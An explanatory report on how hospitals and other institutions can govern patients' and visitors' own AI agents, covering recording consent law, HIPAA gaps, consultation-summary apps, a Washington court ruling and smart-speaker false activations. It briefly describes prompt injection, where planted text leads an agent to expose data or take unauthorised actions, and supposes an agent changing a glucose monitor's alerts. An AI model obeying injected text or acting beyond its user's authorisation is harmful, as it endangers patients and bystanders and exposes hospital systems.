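# AI Agents That Answer to Visitors and Patients: How Hospitals, Workplaces and Other Institutions Can Govern Them

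## What is a visitor's AI agent, and what does it touch?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a person's instructions by taking actions, such as sending messages or filling in forms. It is built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A visitor's agent answers to a person who is inside an institution or using its systems, not to the institution. It might run on the phone of a hospital patient, a hotel guest or a client in a law office. The institution did not choose it and may not know it is there.

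An agent differs from a chatbot because it takes actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which pursue a goal with little supervision. Operator, an early agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled through web pages to order groceries or book flights. In a hospital, a chatbot might explain a blood test to a patient, while an agent might also message the care team about it, creating work for the staff who have to answer. The two are hard to separate in practice because one app can do both within a minute.

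The *user* is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, such as a patient, relative, client or guest. The information at stake may be someone else's. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Campos downloaded his elderly father's clinical notes and, with permission, took blood results from his father's patient portal (the website where patients see their records), then put them through several chatbots to find the cause of a rash. The *host* is the institution whose rooms, networks or computer systems the agent enters. The *provider* is the company or project that supplies the agent. It may receive what the agent records, but it might receive nothing if the agent runs entirely on the user's own device.

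A *bystander* is anyone the agent hears, sees or reads about who did not choose it, such as a nurse or the patient in the next bed. A sister whose breast cancer appears in a patient's family history is a bystander too, even if she has never entered the building.

An agent "answers to" its user in the sense that it takes the user's instructions, but it may not serve the user's interests. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish agents that act only for their users from agents that a large technology company controls and shapes to its own business, and they expected the company-controlled agents to come first. Outsiders can also take over an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text or speech where the agent will read or hear it and then follow it as if its user had said it. Prompt injection works because most AI models cannot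 reliably tell the material they are processing from the instructions they should follow, according to BCS, the British chartered institute for IT.

The closest figures on how many patients might bring an AI agent are for chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 34% of US adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 20% said they use them to understand lab results. Among people aged 65 and over, the overall share was 17%. Older people make up a larger share of hospital patients than of the general population, so use among hospital patients may well be lower than 34%. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a poll from early 2026 in which 13% of US adults had uploaded personal medical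 information, such as test results or doctors' notes, to an AI tool.

### The host's AI, the employee's AI and the visitor's agent

Hospitals already run AI, such as ambient scribes, which record consultations and draft clinicians' notes. A hospital chooses its scribe, has the chance to test it, signs a contract with its maker and can switch it off. It can also tell patients that it uses AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults call such disclosure extremely or very important. Hospitals and clinics do not always provide it. Campos and colleagues describe a patient who had exchanged friendly messages with a clinic representative named Jennifer, asked to say hello to her at the appointment, and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. That clinic knew it was running a chatbot and could have told the patient, but a nurse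 who does not know about an agent on a patient's phone cannot warn anyone about it.

An employee's personal AI is harder for the hospital to see. A nurse might paste handover notes into a chatbot account she pays for herself. The hospital did not choose that chatbot and has no contract with its provider. But it employs the nurse, so it can set a policy, train her in it, offer her an approved tool instead, and discipline her if she keeps using the chatbot for this work.

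A visitor's agent comes with neither contract. The patient has no job to lose and has had no training. She may have accepted some terms when she signed the admission forms or opened her portal account, but those are a weak substitute. The host can ask her to stop, restrict the guest Wi-Fi, suspend the account or, in some places, ask her to leave. How well these sanctions work depends on why the person is there. A hotel can turn a guest away fairly easily, while a hospital is unlikely to discharge a patient halfway through pneumonia treatment for using an app.

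A hospital can't tell from a product's name which of these situations it is in. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a policy paper, describes staff at the health system AdventHealth using a version of ChatGPT to write up their calls to discharged patients. A nurse there might also have ChatGPT on her own phone, and so might her patient. OpenAI would supply all three, but the hospital would have a contract with it only for the version it adopted.

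### Three days on a shared ward

Suppose a patient goes into an American hospital with pneumonia and spends three days in a room with one other patient. She has connected the AI assistant on her phone to her account on the hospital's portal. On the first morning she sets it to record the ward round, when the doctors go from bed to bed, because she is feverish and does not expect to remember what they tell her. It keeps recording when they turn to the other patient. On the second day her blood results appear in the portal. The assistant reads them, finds a kidney value outside the normal range, and messages the care team to ask whether her antibiotic dose should change. On the third day her first bill arrives, and the assistant questions a charge for a scan that it cannot find in her records.

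The patient is invented, but her requests are not unusual. Campos and colleagues report that some patients already use language models to write to their clinicians, and they expected agents to later request prescription renewals and contest denied insurance claims. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that an agent could, among other things, challenge unfair charges for its user. They also hope agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly the wealthy now get from lawyers and personal assistants. A sick person alone in a hospital would probably benefit from that help.

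She wants to understand her treatment, catch mistakes and not overpay. She probably also wants privacy, which can conflict with those aims. In the KFF poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had shared their own.

The hospital has reason to welcome the assistant because a patient who follows her treatment and asks good questions is easier to look after. But it also has to keep the roommate's information confidential, protect its computer systems and keep its nurses from spending too much of their shift answering questions from software. If something goes wrong, it will want to know who asked for what.

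The roommate mostly wants to be left out of the recording. A person in a hospital bed cannot step outside when the doctors arrive, and may be asleep, confused or simply unaware that a phone across the room is listening. The roommate has no account with the provider and gets nothing from the arrangement. (The roommate may of course have an assistant too, in which case each patient is the other's bystander.)

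OpenAI, one provider of these agents, asks policymakers to ensure that patients can direct AI tools to their laboratory, pharmacy and medical records, and to extend this to appointments and referrals. It argues that AI cannot offer meaningful, personalised support without the complete picture. That is plausible, but such access is also good for business. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users find it very hard to switch to a competitor's agent once their own has learned about them over years. A volunteer project whose agent keeps everything on the phone might want much less access.

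### Where the agent meets the hospital

The assistant can record the room, connect to the hospital's network or devices, and act in the hospital's systems through the patient's account. Each of these puts different people at risk.

An agent can record using only a phone with a microphone and a mobile signal, so the hospital's passwords and firewalls cannot prevent it. Recording most exposes bystanders, such as a roommate whose diagnosis ends up in the transcript, a nurse who makes an offhand remark, or relatives visiting the next bed. It can also harm the patient if the agent's provider keeps the recording for purposes she did not expect or if the transcript gets a dose wrong. Apps that let patients record their consultations already raise some of these problems, but an agent may also act on what it records.

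Connection covers the guest Wi-Fi, bedside tablets, printers and medical devices. An agent on the guest network can do little to clinical systems through it unless the hospital has connected the two. If it has, the hospital is at risk, and so are all the patients who rely on those systems. An agent may also connect to the patient's own devices. Campos and colleagues imagine an agent changing the alert settings on a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that tracks blood sugar. That might be convenient at home, but on a ward the staff may be counting on those alerts, and if they stop, the user herself is in danger.

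When the assistant acts through the patient's account, it has no authority of its own and uses hers. This is *delegation*, in which a user authorizes an agent to do things the user is already entitled to do. The *scope* of the delegation is the data and actions it covers, and *revocation* means ending the agent's access before it expires. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that the dispute is over the mode of execution, meaning whether a machine may read messages or place an order for an account holder who is clearly entitled to do so herself. They also note that some of the risk falls on people who delegated nothing, including the system's operator and its other users. Of their two examples, a shopping site and a messaging service, the messaging service is closer to a hospital portal, because a portal inbox contains many messages that other people wrote.

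On the ward, an assistant's mistakes would hurt the patient first, because they go out under her name. Staff then have to deal with the messages and may not be able to tell who wrote them. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that work through a browser where the user is already logged in, and say that competent browser use has undermined the older ways of telling automated visitors from human ones. Prompt injection also does its worst damage here. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that when an assistant has access to email, files or business systems, an injected instruction can expose data or trigger unauthorised actions.

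An error at one point of contact can also cause another elsewhere. The recording from the first morning contains two patients' conversations with the same doctors. If the assistant mixes up the two conversations, the message it sends through the portal on the second day could put the roommate's diagnosis in the wrong person's medical record.

### Why the hospital's AI rules do not reach it

A hospital that adopts an AI tool has several chances to control it. It can compare suppliers, test the tool on its own data, write security and audit terms into the contract, train the staff who will use it, and stop paying if it works badly. The hospital has none of these chances with a patient's own AI assistant, because it did not buy the assistant and has no agreement with the company behind it.

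*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, June 2026) examines this gap for health chatbots that patients choose for themselves. Xie and colleagues suggest that hospitals could demand audit logs and clear labelling of data sources before buying a product, connecting it to the record system or putting it on a list of preferred apps. Those conditions are sensible, but they bind only a provider that wants something from the hospital, and an assistant that gets in through the patient's own login needs no agreement with it. Xie and colleagues accept a version of this limit, since they do not expect clinicians to be able to get such disclosures from a company during an appointment.

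Rules aimed at the product solve only part of the problem. According to Xie and colleagues, existing frameworks for health AI concentrate on safety checks before release, developers' duties and monitoring afterwards. They offer little guidance on how clinicians should judge output from a system the hospital does not oversee, or how to record responsibility when that output shaped a decision. In a shared room, a patient's assistant could also pass every test of accuracy and security and still record the roommate, because that harm comes from where the patient uses it rather than from a defect.

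Privacy law has a similar limit. OpenAI's paper says that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, provides strong protections when companies use health data within the healthcare system. Outside that system, the paper only recommends that companies "also apply strong protections". HIPAA protects the patient's blood result while it is in the hospital's computers, but once she gives it to a consumer assistant, its safety may depend largely on the AI provider's promises and any consumer law that applies.

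Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Xie and colleagues expect it to be split among patients, clinicians, health systems and developers when a patient comes to harm by following a chatbot's advice. Their argument is conceptual and concerns tools that mostly give advice, which a patient can ignore. An agent that sends the message itself doesn't give the patient that chance. Kolt asks what unspoken limits apply to a broad instruction, and the bill on the third day is an example. If the patient said only "sort this out", it is unclear whether she authorised a polite question, a formal dispute or a refusal to pay, and the billing office can find out only by asking her.

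Xie and colleagues think a complete ban on patients' AI tools may be neither feasible nor desirable in many settings. Without a ban, a hospital can still set rules for recording in its own rooms, decide what its guest network reaches and what a portal account can do, and tell its staff how to respond when they discover that a bedside phone is picking up conversation.

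## May a patient bring an AI that records the consultation?

In most US states, a patient can legally record her own consultation without asking the doctor. About eleven states require everyone in the conversation to agree first, and a hospital in any state may have its own rule. Until recently, few did. For *Audio-/Videorecording Clinic Visits for Patient's Personal Use in the United States*, Barr, Bonasia and colleagues (2018) contacted 49 of the largest US health systems. None reported a policy written for patients' recordings, though two had a broader policy that would cover them. Yet of the 524 members of the public who answered the team's online survey in 2017, 18.7% had recorded a visit, including 2.7% who did it secretly.

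Those patients left with a recording. An AI app also gives patients a written account of the visit and a to-do list. Often the hospital's own AI is listening to the same conversation. More than a quarter of US practices now use ambient scribes, according to STAT News' *After hospitals, patients get a turn to bring AI into the doctor’s office* (2026).

### What the apps record, and what they hold back

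Kin Health, VisitRecall, Advoca and AlignCare all record a consultation on the patient's phone and turn it into a plain-language summary, but they differ quite a lot in other ways.

Kin, a free iPhone app, explains the medical terms, lists next steps such as prescriptions to fill and specialists to see, and lets the user share summaries with relatives. It also connects to GoodRx, a US drug-coupon company, and can prompt the patient to sign up for a coupon if the doctor prescribes an expensive drug. VisitRecall, which costs $4.99 a month after a trial, also suggests questions while the doctor is still talking. Its maker promises that recordings stay on the phone, but outside companies do the AI processing, so presumably some of what the doctor said has to leave the phone.

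AlignCare lets users play back the recording and read a transcript, and charges for summaries, translations and an assistant called Nora that answers questions about the visit. The app adds follow-up appointments to its own calendar and reminds people to take their pills. According to its App Store listing, it may also use identifiers and usage data to track people across other companies' apps. Advoca is free and also takes general health questions, according to *Advoca app*, a guide from the British charity Epilepsy Action. Advoca's founder, the former NHS doctor Michael Trueman, keeps drug doses out of the summaries to limit the harm from a mistake.

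These apps are barely agents, since the user takes most of the actions, but what a hospital decides about them will also matter for agents that record. The apps have few users so far. STAT found that downloads were often in the single-digit thousands, and in Apple's store Kin has 21 ratings, AlignCare six and VisitRecall three.

Kin's users cannot see the transcript or play the full recording, though they can delete it. Arpan Parikh, Kin's chief executive, told STAT that withholding this material eases health systems' concerns and gives the app "a much better shot at adoption" by medical practices. Advoca gives patients the transcript, which Trueman calls a safety feature because a patient who thinks the summary looks wrong can check it against the transcript.

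On patient safety, Trueman has the better argument. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) compared AI and human-written summaries of transcribed visits, and found that the AI summaries were less correct and more often included things that were not in the conversation. Newer models may well do better, but a Kin user can't find out whether hers did. Parikh's reason is commercial and perhaps sound, since an app that hospitals tolerate may help more patients than one they ban. But it means that hospitals have already influenced what a patient can see in an app that supposedly answers to her.

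### One-party and all-party consent

US recording laws differ mainly in how many people must consent. Federal law and most states require only *one-party consent*, so anyone taking part in a conversation may record it, because her own consent is enough. Under *all-party consent*, everyone in the conversation must agree. Neither rule lets a patient record a conversation she is not part of, such as one between the doctors and her roommate.

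The usual count is 39 one-party states plus the District of Columbia, and 11 all-party states. Barr and colleagues took those figures from a legal analysis, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* gives the same number of all-party states for 2026. Blum's *Dear doctor* (2026) lists the all-party states as California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Washington.

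The count is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Michigan is on the list, yet a Michigan appeals court held in *Sullivan v. Gray* (1982) that the state's eavesdropping law does not stop participants from recording their own conversations. Coons (2026), in *Recording medical visits is your legal right*, notes that a few states apply different rules to phone calls and in-person conversations. In a video appointment, the doctor and patient may also be in different states, and Coons advises following the stricter rule when in doubt. A hospital writing a policy should read its own state's statute and case law.

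Coons, a biomedical scientist, argues that an office policy cannot make a lawful recording illegal. That is right, and staff who tell a patient in North Carolina that she is breaking the law are misinforming her. But Coons also wants practices to give up any veto, and that does not follow from recording law. A doctor who objects in a one-party state can still end the appointment, as Blum points out. The patient has committed no crime and has also lost her consultation. (Disability law may limit how far a hospital can go with a patient who needs the recording.)

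In the UK, patients don't have to ask permission to record their consultations, although asking is good manners, according to *Remote consulting*, the insurer AXA Health's guidance for clinicians. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, expects doctors to ask before they record patients, so the patient has more freedom to record despite having less power in the consultation. AXA Health suggests that doctors assume a remote consultation is being recorded, which is probably also good advice in US states where only one party has to consent to a recording.

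### UCSF Health's rule

UCSF Health, the hospital system of the University of California, San Francisco, lets its clinicians use an AI scribe if the patient agrees, and the patient can ask for a pause at any point. UCSF deletes the audio within 30 days, uses it only to write the note, and will not give the patient a copy. It tells patients that recordings on their own devices are "generally not permitted". Its reasons are that California law protects the privacy of staff and clinicians, that private recordings aren't stored in a secure system, and that nobody reviews them for accuracy.

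California requires everyone in a conversation to consent to its being recorded, so the law rules out secret recording but allows a patient to record with the doctor's agreement. The same law applies to the hospital's AI scribe, so hospitals ask for consent. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) is meant to help clinics get it. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, UC San Diego Health, which is part of the same university as UCSF, requires written consent every year, plus spoken consent at each visit from the patient and everyone else in the exam room. They could consent to a patient's recording in the same way. UCSF is free to tell its clinicians to refuse, but California law doesn't require it to.

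The security reason is stronger. UCSF can inspect its scribe supplier but not the app on a patient's phone, which might track its users for advertisers. However, a plain voice recording that never leaves the phone exposes the clinician much less than an app that uploads everything, and UCSF's wording covers both. Most of the sensitive information also belongs to the patient, who can already download her notes and give them to anyone she likes. The remaining risk is to the clinician, whose voice and offhand remarks are recorded, and to any other people discussed.

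Hospitals' own arrangements are not always reassuring either. *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (The Markup, 2026) cites Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, as saying that contracts between health systems and AI suppliers vary widely, including on whether the supplier may train its models on recordings or transcripts. UCSF's arrangement is more reassuring because it publishes its deletion period and rules out training.

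UCSF seems to confuse a recording with a summary when it gives accuracy as a reason. An audio file doesn't need a reviewer to make it accurate. An AI summary might, so UCSF has a point about the apps. But when its own clinicians check for accuracy, they review the scribe's draft note. UCSF asks patients to report anything in the notes that doesn't look right, and a patient without a recording has to do that from memory. Coons cites a study in which 21.1% of patients who read their visit notes reported a mistake, and 42.3% of those patients, or about 9% of all the readers, considered it serious. Some of the patients who reported mistakes will have misremembered, and a recording would help to show which.

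A health service can instead offer patients its own recording app. Alberta Health Services' *My Care Conversations Consult Recording App* describes a free app that the public health service in Alberta, Canada, offers patients for recording appointments. The app reminds users not to record in public spaces and to tell the clinician that they would like to record. Supplying the app addresses much of the security concern, and patients don't have to rely on memory.

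### Why HIPAA stops at the patient's phone

HIPAA applies only to health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them, which the law calls business associates. A scribe company is a business associate, and HIPAA Journal describes how Abridge, one of the large suppliers, signs an agreement to that effect with each hospital it works for. A patient is neither a provider nor a contractor, and the app she chooses handles data for her, not for the hospital. Two recordings of the same conversation can therefore have quite different protection, depending on whose device made them.

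So a hospital also can't cite HIPAA to stop a patient from recording her own visit. Coons calls that using the law backward. The hospital still has to protect the information it holds about other patients.

That leaves the app's user agreement and any state privacy law, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told STAT. Some developers say they follow HIPAA's standards voluntarily, in some cases because they hope to sell to hospitals later, but they can change their terms whenever they want. Andrea Downing, a security researcher who founded a patients' data-rights group, looks first for clauses that allow targeted advertising and won't use an app that has them.

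The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule fills a little of the gap. It applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records for consumers, and the Commission amended it in 2024 to make clear that it covers health apps. An app is covered only if it is technically able to draw information from more than one source. AlignCare, which stores uploaded documents alongside recordings, probably meets that test more clearly than an app that only records. A covered company must notify its users and the Commission after a breach of unsecured health data, including when the company itself shares the data without the user's authorisation. The Commission first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, alleging that it had passed users' health information to companies such as Facebook and Google. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

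But the rule mostly applies after something has gone wrong. It doesn't limit how long an app may keep a recording or restrict sharing that the user has properly authorised. It requires notice to the app's users, so a nurse whose voice is in a leaked recording might never learn of the leak.

### What recordings do for patients and clinicians

Researchers have studied recorded consultations for over 40 years, and the results are mostly favourable. Barr and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, 18 of them trials, in which 71% of patients played their recordings back and 68% shared them with a relative or carer.

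Recordings seem to improve patients' memory modestly. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* describes a trial by Bruera and colleagues in which patients who had an audiotape as well as written material recalled 88% of the information, compared with 80% in the control group. The control group therefore forgot only 20%, although a common claim in this literature is that patients forget up to 80% of what they hear. How much people seem to forget probably depends a lot on how researchers ask them.

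*Providing routine digital recordings of clinic visits to patients* (Barr, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2026), from Paul Barr's group at Dartmouth, gives the best account of ordinary use. The group interviewed 67 people at three US clinics that routinely gave patients recordings: a family practice in Michigan, a cancer clinic in Texas and a neurology clinic in Arizona. Of the 32 patients interviewed, 30 had recorded a visit, and 28 of those had listened back. About half said that a relative or carer had listened too. Some patients used the recordings to check what they had forgotten to tell the doctor, and one replayed good news when feeling low.

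Clinicians at these sites reported that they explained things more carefully and took fewer follow-up calls. Partway through an operation, one surgeon found that his note didn't say whether the patient had a particular symptom, and got the answer from the video. At the Arizona clinic, doctors who recorded paid 10% less for malpractice insurance. Three of the neurology clinicians had refused to record because they thought it intrusive.

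These were enthusiasts, however, since the researchers picked clinics that had already chosen to share recordings, and local champions of recording invited people to take part. Clinicians elsewhere are more divided. In the 2018 survey, 28.3% of 456 clinicians had recorded a visit for a patient's use, but among those who gave an opinion on patients having recordings, more were concerned (48.5%) than supportive (36.1%). A later survey of 360 oncologists, which the Dartmouth group also cites, found that 96% allowed recording and 75% were comfortable with it, though half still worried that it could discourage people from discussing sensitive matters.

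Secret recording raises different concerns about trust. *Patients Covertly Recording Clinical Encounters* (Tsulukidze, Grande and colleagues, 2015) analysed 62 online articles and discussions. It found that erosion of trust was one of the main themes and that advice about how to respond was confused and conflicting.

There is less evidence on patients' recordings in hospitals, whether open or secret. In *'What are you hiding from me?'*, Ryan, Weir and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 hospital patients and relatives in Australia about patients recording their own encounters with staff. The interviews help explain motives for recording but can't show how often it helps or harms.

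Better trials are coming. *The feasibility of sharing digital audio-recordings of clinic visits online* (Barr, Masel and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with older adults in primary care. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health at Dartmouth, a larger trial at three sites will compare audio plus the usual written summary with the summary alone in 336 older patients with diabetes and other conditions. Vanderbilt Health's *Audio notes improve self care in older adults* (2023) reports funding of $3.3 million over five years, so full results may not arrive until 2028.

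Nearly all of this research predates AI summaries. The Dartmouth interviews date from 2016 and 2017, and even the large trial tests audio, so the research doesn't show that Kin or AlignCare offers the benefits of a tape. A summary leaves out the doctor's tone and the patient's own words, which some of the Dartmouth patients valued, and it can be wrong in ways that a tape can't. But in one British trial, 39% of primary care patients never listened to their tape, and more of them might have read a page of text. Nobody has yet shown whether that wider use would outweigh the drawbacks of a summary.

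### Hospitals' worries and the case for equal rights

Gerke expects hospitals to be unhappy about the apps partly because a recording could become evidence in a malpractice claim, but that evidence could help either side. One of the neurology clinicians in the Dartmouth study saw recordings as protection, because patients often complain that he never told them something when he did. The insurance discount suggests that at least one insurer agreed. A recording would hurt a doctor who did leave out a warning, but a hospital would find it awkward to tell patients that it objects to recording for that reason.

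Conflicting summaries are a newer concern. Some hospital AI scribes now write a summary for the patient as well as a note for the doctor, as *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* (2026) describes, so a patient who brings her own AI may go home with two summaries of the same conversation. Srinath Adusumalli, chief health information officer at the University of Pennsylvania Health System, told STAT that any difference between the two could cause confusion. If one tells her to stop a drug before surgery and the other doesn't mention it, she may not know what to do, but she has a reason to check that she wouldn't have with a single wrong summary. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether patients would notice the difference and phone the clinic, or just follow whichever version they read last.

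Karandeep Singh, chief AI officer at UC San Diego Health, thinks AI scribes have made patients feel freer to ask to record their visits, because a patient who signs a form letting the hospital record her is less likely to think it rude to ask for the same thing. Singh wants patients to have "the same rights that we do" over the conversation, and proposes that doctor and patient start each visit by asking each other for permission to record. But he also thinks a hospital that approves an app it can't inspect accepts some of the risk that the conversation becomes public.

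Mutual consent would work under either kind of state law, and it removes the secrecy that most damages trust. Asking takes perhaps half a minute. However, refusing is harder for the patient. She may agree to the doctor's scribe because she needs the appointment and doesn't want to annoy the doctor, while the doctor can refuse her device with much less risk. It would be fairer if either person's refusal switched off both devices, although a doctor who relies on a scribe would then have a reason to agree even if she were uncomfortable. Mutual consent also covers only the people who are asked, and a doctor who agrees to a memory aid has not obviously agreed to an agent sending her words to an insurer.

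Consent also has to cover the recording itself. Several developers told STAT that patients should ask to use a "note-taker" and avoid the word "record", and Blum repeats this advice. It is poor advice, especially in a state where all parties must consent to being recorded. A doctor who says yes to a note-taker might picture a relative with a pen, and could reasonably feel tricked on learning that an app kept the audio.

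### May the patient have the hospital's recording?

If the hospital is already recording, the simplest solution would be to give the patient a copy, which avoids the need for a second device or an unknown app. UCSF won't do this because it considers the audio a temporary aid and not part of the official medical record. In August 2026 a court in Washington State accepted a similar argument.

The case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, concerned a video appointment at The Vancouver Clinic that spring. Gail Renee Raphael and her doctor discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. An ambient scribe called DAX had recorded the visit, and Raphael asked the court to order the clinic to give her the audio. Washington law entitles patients to their recorded healthcare information, except information compiled solely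 for purposes such as administration. On August 7 the trial judge ruled that helping a doctor write a note is an "administrative purpose", so the exception applied. Henry reported the ruling for the American Medical Association in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* (2026). The association had filed a brief supporting the clinic. The brief compared the audio to dictation or handwritten notes, which contain no finished professional judgment.

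The comparison works for a doctor dictating alone but is weaker for a recording in which half the words are the patient's. The ruling also comes from one trial court interpreting one state's statute, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* (2026) suggests that more such cases may follow.

The equivalent question under HIPAA is whether the audio belongs to the "designated record set", the records a patient has a right to see and correct. *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare*, from the law firm Thompson Coburn, tells providers to settle this in their policies. *All about AI scribes*, from another law firm, McDermott, warns that the recording may become part of the record by default if a busy doctor puts off finishing the note. In Britain, AXA Health tells clinicians that any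 recording they or their organisation make is part of the clinical record, which is nearly the reverse of the Washington ruling.

Washington also requires everyone in a conversation to consent to its recording, so a patient there can't lawfully record a visit if her doctor refuses. Under this ruling, she has no right to the clinic's audio either. A hospital can defend refusing to let her record or refusing to share its own audio. If it does both, the only complete account of the conversation is one that the hospital controls and will soon delete.

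## How are the other people in the room protected?

A patient and her doctor can ask each other for permission before recording. The patient in the next bed is less protected, because recording law helps only if somebody notices the phone.

There is little research on how patients' agents affect roommates, but smart speakers and care-home cameras have put people in a similar position. One member of a household buys a speaker and everyone else lives with it, and families put cameras in the rooms of relatives in care homes. The speakers show how often a listening device records people by accident. The cameras are probably the better guide to policy, because many US states have laws that let a roommate veto them.

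### Why smart speakers record by accident

A smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo waits for its wake word, usually "Alexa", before it answers a question or carries out a command. To detect the word, it has to process every sound in the room. A small program on the device scores how closely the latest sound matches the wake word. If the score passes a set threshold, the speaker lights up, records what follows and sends it to the company's servers, where more powerful software works out the command. Some companies also check on their servers whether anyone actually said the wake word, as *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes, but this check happens after the recording has left the room.

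No activation threshold for a smart speaker suits everyone, because a high one makes the owner repeat herself and a low one makes the speaker record people who weren't talking to it. Manufacturers probably have more reason to please the owner, because she notices a missed command at once, while a guest may never notice a false activation.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake. They put speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of television from 12 shows, twice in the US and twice in the UK. A camera filmed the lights that come on when a speaker activates, and the team counted an activation as false if the subtitles around that moment did not contain the wake word.

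The worst speaker, a Harman Kardon model that ran Microsoft's Cortana assistant, had 54 different false activations in the US tests. Most false activations on most devices lasted only a few seconds, though on Apple's HomePod about one in ten lasted ten seconds or more. The paper's headline rate of 0.95 false activations an hour is a worst case, from one Echo Dot during *Riverdale*. The figure of up to 19 a day reported in the press comes from a preliminary analysis that Dubois and colleagues have since replaced.

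Nurses often say some of the phrases that set off the speakers. "Hey, how you feeling" activated the HomePod, which should respond to "Hey Siri", and "want some water?" activated an Echo Dot set to respond to "Amazon". The researchers often couldn't reproduce the effect by reading the lines aloud, so the person's voice and the background noise seem to matter too. They also found signs that unclear speech, heavy accents and low voices caused more false activations. This is worrying on a ward, where patients mumble, wear oxygen masks and may not have English as their first language.

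These tests are now history. The team ran them between November 2019 and February 2020, and current devices may do better.

### What happened to the recordings

In May 2018 a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Amazon Echo had recorded them talking at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees, as the Seattle television station KIRO 7 first reported. Amazon said the Echo had activated on a word that sounded like "Alexa", then mistook background conversation for a request to send a message and for the name of a contact. According to Amazon, Alexa then asked aloud whether it had the right person and mistook more of the conversation for the word "right".

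Spoken confirmation is a weak safeguard when several people in the room are talking, as they usually are on a ward. An agent that needed a tap on the screen before sending anything would not have sent that recording.

In 2019 journalists found that people were also listening to some recordings. Bloomberg reported in April that thousands of Amazon workers reviewed clips from Echo speakers to improve Alexa. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant clips from a contractor and found 153 that the device should not have recorded. Later that month a contractor told The Guardian that the people who checked Siri's accuracy for Apple regularly heard private conversations, including some between doctors and patients, and presumably none of those doctors had agreed to this.

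All three companies changed their practices within months. Apple suspended the checks, then resumed them using its own employees and only for users who opted in. Google also made human review opt-in, while Amazon let users opt out. Such changes can be temporary. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models keep their voice recordings off its servers.

The financial penalties came later. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long and undermined parents' requests to delete them. In early 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims over accidental Siri recordings, and in January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims over its assistant. Apple and Google both denied wrongdoing. A federal judge allowed a nationwide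 class action by Alexa users to go ahead in July 2025.

Apple's settlement offered up to $20 per device to owners who said Siri had activated during a private conversation. It offered nothing to a guest in the same conversation who owned no Apple device. The changes to settings didn't help guests either, because only the account holder could use them. As Dubois and colleagues point out, a speaker can record people who never accepted its privacy policy, even if the owner did. A device in a shared hospital room can likewise record a patient's roommate who never accepted its policy.

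### Three days in a four-bed room

The speaker tests allow a rough estimate for a hospital room. Suppose four patients each have a device that waits for a wake word, and each device misfires as often as the worst speaker in the US tests. That speaker had 54 different false activations across two 134-hour runs, or about 0.2 an hour if each happened in only one run and about 0.4 if each happened in both.

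Suppose also that people talk, or a television plays, within range of the devices for six hours a day. Over three days, or 18 hours, each device would make between four and seven accidental recordings, and the four together would make roughly 15 to 30. At four or five seconds each, the recordings would contain about two minutes of sound at most. A newer Echo Dot set to "Alexa" would make only about three recordings in that time, since it misfired 0.18 times an hour even during the show that triggered it most often.

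The six hours is a guess, and ward talk differs from television. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that accidental recording is a smaller problem than deliberate recording. An agent that a patient deliberately leaves listening would hear all 18 hours. Even a ten-minute recording of one ward round could capture more of a roommate's medical history than four speakers activating by accident would in three days.

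Seconds of audio are also a poor measure of harm, since a doctor can disclose an HIV diagnosis in less than five. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, reviewed 117 papers and found that two-thirds of the empirical research on privacy was quantitative. They warn that researchers who rely on numbers can miss the norms and relationships that privacy depends on. Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2022), in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy*, reviewed 126 papers on connected homes, which they take to include care homes, and concluded that researchers had not paid enough attention to homes with several different kinds of user.

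### What people on a ward expect

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, fits the ward well. In this theory, privacy means that information moves in the ways people expect in a particular setting, rather than that it stays secret, and it is violated when information moves in some other way. Whether there is a violation depends on who passes on the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

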